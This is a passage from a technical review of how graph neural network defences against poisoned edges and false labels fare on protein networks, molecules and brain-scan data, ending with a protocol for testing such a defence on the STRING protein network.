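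Low homophily is also a problem for cancer genes. *Disentangling Heterogeneous Molecular Networks for Multi‐Omics‐Driven Cancer Driver Discovery* points out that a protein that drives cancer often interacts with proteins that don't, so averaging over neighbours mixes the two signals. A defence that down-weights edges between neighbours that disagree would down-weight many real interactions. GNNGuard's similarity rule, which removed every edge from one heterophilous benchmark graph, could do the same here if interacting proteins had dissimilar features.

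But neighbours can be informative without being similar. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a person who shares only a few interests with each friend, though the friends together cover all of the person's interests.

Having many neighbours makes a protein's prediction harder to flip with false edges, but less so when some of its true neighbours support the wrong answer. *Learning Unknown from Correlations* (2021) used a version of the STRING database whose human part has 15,335 proteins and 593,397 interactions, or about 77 neighbours per protein. In the plain-average example, a node with 77 true neighbours that all support the right answer needs 79 false ones to flip its prediction. If only 46 support the right answer and the other 31 support the wrong one, the total score is 1 + 46 − 31 = 16, and 17 false neighbours are enough.

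High neighbour counts also make some uncertainty estimates useless. UAG learns data uncertainty from the number of different labels near each node. In ogbn-proteins, where the average protein has about 600 neighbours, that number would probably be close to its maximum for almost every protein, so UAG couldn't use it to distinguish attacked proteins from clean ones.

### Molecules: every bond matters

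Ignoring hydrogens, ethanol is a chain of two carbon atoms followed by one oxygen atom. If the features record only the element, carbon and oxygen have zero similarity, so GNNGuard would delete the bond between them, even though that bond is real and is part of what makes ethanol an alcohol.

Such mistakes do more damage in small graphs. Deleting one paper from Cora removes 0.04% of the nodes, while deleting one of ethanol's three heavy atoms removes a third. Ennadir and colleagues argue against using node-level defences to classify whole graphs, because down-weighting nodes can interrupt the flow of information and lower accuracy on clean graphs, and the defender doesn't know in advance which graphs have been attacked. They instead change the readout, the step that combines all the node vectors into one.

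UM-GNN's student has a different problem with molecules: if its only input is a list of elements, it can't distinguish molecules made of the same atoms. Ethanol and dimethyl ether each contain two carbons, six hydrogens and an oxygen, so the student must make the same prediction for both, even though ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas. Richer atom features, such as the number of hydrogens attached to each atom, would separate them, but those features come from the bonds.

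### Weighting whole molecules

Since a molecule's label is usually less reliable than its bonds, it often makes more sense to down-weight the whole molecule during training:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f(G_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $G_i$ is a molecule, $y_i$ is its recorded label, and $\ell$ measures the model's error. A small weight $w_i$ reduces what the model learns from that molecule, but the model still uses every bond at full strength. A weight on a single bond changes how the model processes the molecule, both during training and afterwards. Weighting whole molecules can therefore limit the harm from false labels, but not from a false bond in a molecule the model has to classify later.

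Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOLAR*, developed a method that down-weights molecules in effect, though it doesn't set the weights directly. It predicts the probability $p_c$ that a molecule truly belongs to class $c$, and learns a table $O_{ac}$ of how often a molecule of class $c$ gets recorded as class $a$. It then calculates the probability that a recorded label $a$ is correct:

$$\rho=\frac{O_{aa}\,p_a}{\sum_c O_{ac}\,p_c}$$

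Suppose a database lists a molecule as active, but the model gives it only a 5% chance of being active. If 90% of active molecules and 10% of inactive ones are recorded as active, then the probability that this molecule is active, given its record, is $\rho=0.045/0.14=0.32$, so the record is probably wrong. MOLAR uses these recording rates when it trains the model to predict the recorded label. Here, the label changes the model's score only 29% as much as it would in ordinary training.

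Wang and colleagues tested this on seven drug-discovery datasets with two sets of labels. The training labels come from cheap single-dose screens, and the more reliable test labels come from follow-up experiments at several doses. The two labels disagree for 25.5% to 81.5% of the molecules that have both, depending on the dataset. Laboratories mostly retest molecules that looked active the first time, so these percentages aren't error rates for the whole screen.

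The reliability score detected the disagreements with an AUC of 0.76, better than predictive entropy. That makes sense because entropy ignores the recorded label. If a model predicts with high confidence that a molecule is inactive but the database lists it as active, the entropy is low even though the label is suspicious.

MOLAR's average AUC on the seven datasets was 71.3%, compared with 67.1% for the best rival and 60.1% for GIN, the GNN that MOLAR uses to process the bonds. On four other datasets with 30% of labels flipped at random, MOLAR scored 78.5% and GIN 63.8%. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from handling false labels, because MOLAR also uses a text description of each molecule, and none of the five altered versions that Wang and colleagues tested removed the table of recording errors altogether.

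Neither experiment involved an attacker. If someone mislabelled most of a family of similar molecules, the model would probably distrust the few correct labels.

Epistemic uncertainty seems to be a poor guide to false labels. *Uncertainty quantification of molecular property prediction with Bayesian neural networks* (2019) reports that adding noise to a molecular dataset raised aleatoric uncertainty but changed epistemic uncertainty only slightly. The method used to estimate uncertainty also matters. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) describes one comparison in which ensembles consistently beat Monte Carlo dropout, and another in which no method did well on all four datasets.

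### Brain scans: confident mistakes

In the case study on cocaine use disorder, Pakravan also checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The scans come from the public SUDMEX CONN collection. The model, a temporal graph attention network, builds one vector for each of a scan's three time windows and combines them into a prediction. Its accuracy was 80.0%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127. Some of its wrong predictions had confidences of up to 95%.

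The study had 138 participants and used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the people into five groups and testing on each group in turn after training on the other four. Each time, Pakravan kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on the test group and reported its accuracy on that same group, which probably makes the 80% too high. The five accuracies are all multiples of 1/24, so the groups seem to have contained 24 people each, or 120 in total. Pakravan doesn't explain what happened to the other 18. With 120 people, the 80% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points from chance alone.

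The model was overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, although Pakravan describes it as severely overconfident. Predictions with more than 90% confidence averaged about 95% confidence but were right 87.5% of the time, a gap of 7.5 points. The ECE of 12.7 points is an average of such gaps, so some other groups must have had gaps larger than that average. Predictions with about 70% confidence were all correct, so at least one of these groups was underconfident.

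The epistemic uncertainty result matters more for the defences. Pakravan estimated this uncertainty with 200 passes of Monte Carlo dropout, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it never exceeded 0.12, whether the prediction was right or wrong. A defender who weighted people by $e^{-U}$ would therefore give everyone a weight between 0.89 and 1, which is almost the same as not weighting them.

Pakravan didn't test poisoning, such as adding false edges or changing diagnoses. The study shows that uncertainty estimates can miss ordinary errors, but it doesn't show how an attack would affect those estimates.

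UM-GNN would struggle with SUDMEX CONN for the same reason as with ogbn-proteins, which is that false edges also change the node features. Each brain region has two features, its number of neighbours and its neighbours' average number of neighbours. The dataset also includes structural scans, so the student model could use each region's thickness or volume instead.

### Using measured confidence

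Scientific edges often come with a measure of the evidence behind them. A defender can use it to weight messages, instead of asking a model trained on the suspect graph which edges to trust:

- **Proteins.** STRING gives each association a score between 0 and 1. According to *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025), the evidence includes experiments, co-expression (genes that are active together), genomic context and text mining. By default, STRING hides associations that score below 0.4, as *TraianProt* (2024) notes. A high score in its functional network means that two proteins probably work together, and they may never touch.
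- **Neurons.** In electron-microscope maps, researchers count the synapses between two neurons and often ignore connections with only a few.
- **Nerve fibres.** Tractography software counts the streamlines, or reconstructed paths, between two regions. This is weaker evidence, because a false bundle can contain many streamlines.

In the earlier example, a node has two true neighbours and four false ones. If the true edges score 0.9 and the false ones 0.3, the weighted total is $1+2\times0.9-4\times0.3=1.6$, so the prediction is right. An attacker who can only choose which proteins to link can't change these scores by misleading the model, because the model doesn't produce them.

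An attacker who controls the source can flip the prediction by making the false edges score 0.9 too, which brings the total to −0.8. STRING combines its types of evidence roughly as if they were independent, so one strong type is enough for a high score. An association with a co-expression score of 0.1 and a text-mining score of 0.85 gets about $1-0.9\times0.15=0.87$. Someone who can plant false claims in papers could therefore create a high-scoring edge without faking an experiment. Leaving out the text-mining score would lower this edge's score to 0.1, but would also weaken real associations known mainly from the literature.

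Synapse counts have a similar weakness. If tracing software mistakenly merges two neurons, the resulting false connections are based on real synapses, so they look well supported. An attacker who could alter the software or the proofreading could cause such merges.

### Does measured confidence work better than learned weights?

Measured reliability has long helped predictions on protein networks. *Enhancing the functional content of protein interaction networks* (2012) used reliability scores and shared neighbours to remove doubtful edges and add likely ones, which substantially improved predictions for several protein functions.

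Stanković and Lisica compared two ways of weighting GraphSAGE's messages on ogbn-proteins. Adding up an edge's eight confidence scores gave an AUC of 0.789 and learning how to combine them gave 0.787, so learning the combination did not improve the result. However, the learned weights were based on the same eight scores, not on the model's own uncertainty. Nobody seems to have directly compared measured confidence with uncertainty weights like UAG's.

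In an experiment on ogbn-proteins, *Fishnets* (2023) replaced each score with a simulated measurement, the share of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin whose probability of heads was the true score. $N$ ranged from 20 to 200. For a true score of 0.5, the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.11 with 20 tosses and 0.035 with 200, so an ideal average would give the 200-toss measurement ten times the weight of the 20-toss one. Both models in the test received $N$ as an input, but only the Fishnets model had a built-in step for weighting messages by how much information they carry.

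| Model | Original scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| GCN with 28 layers | 0.795 | 0.647 |
| Fishnets with 20 layers | 0.811 | 0.720 |

The GCN lost 15 points of AUC and Fishnets lost 9, which is good evidence that a GNN benefits from knowing how well each edge was measured. But the noise was random and could never turn a score of zero into a positive one, so it didn't create evidence where there was none. An attacker who could write the records would overstate how much evidence supports a false edge.

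### Checking a defence on one protein network

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict which human genes a cell can't live without, using the STRING network of 15,335 proteins. It could check a defence in four steps, with a set of test genes that it never uses for tuning:

1. **Train a feature-only baseline.** It should read sequences or other data that don't depend on the network. A second baseline that reads only each protein's number of interactions would show whether the GNN has merely learned which proteins are well studied. Suppose the sequence model has an AUC of 0.74, the plain GNN 0.79 and the defended GNN 0.78. The network then adds five points, and the defence costs one of them.
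2. **Measure calibration.** The laboratory should calculate ECE separately for proteins with few interactions, and check whether wrong predictions are more uncertain than right ones. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee either. Stanković and Lisica corrected their models' confidence on mouse proteins and tested them on zebrafish. One of the two models with the highest AUC (0.795) had an ECE of 0.350, while the other's was 0.183.
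3. **Add random false edges and retrain.** Adding 10% means about 59,000 edges. Each needs a confidence score drawn from the real ones, or the defence could spot it too easily. The laboratory should also try concentrating the errors on a few proteins, and compare the defence with equal weights and with STRING's own scores. If the plain GNN falls to 0.77 and the defended one also falls to 0.77, the defence has only made up for its cost on clean data. Small differences need many repeat runs. In *EPGAT* (2020), which predicts essential genes at several STRING cut-offs, the fruit-fly network had only 161 genes labelled essential, so even small changes to the network could shift the AUC significantly.
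4. **Attack the defence itself.** The attacker should know how the defence calculates its weights and choose edges that get past it. He should also be able to change whatever a real attacker could reach, such as the text-mining scores. Mettack can handle a graph of this size, but changing 1% of the edges would mean retraining its stand-in model about 5,900 times. It is more practical to start with PR-BCD against 50 chosen proteins, with a budget proportional to each one's number of neighbours, and retrain the defended model after each attack. If its accuracy on those proteins falls below the sequence model's, the laboratory should use the sequence model wherever it expects such an attacker.
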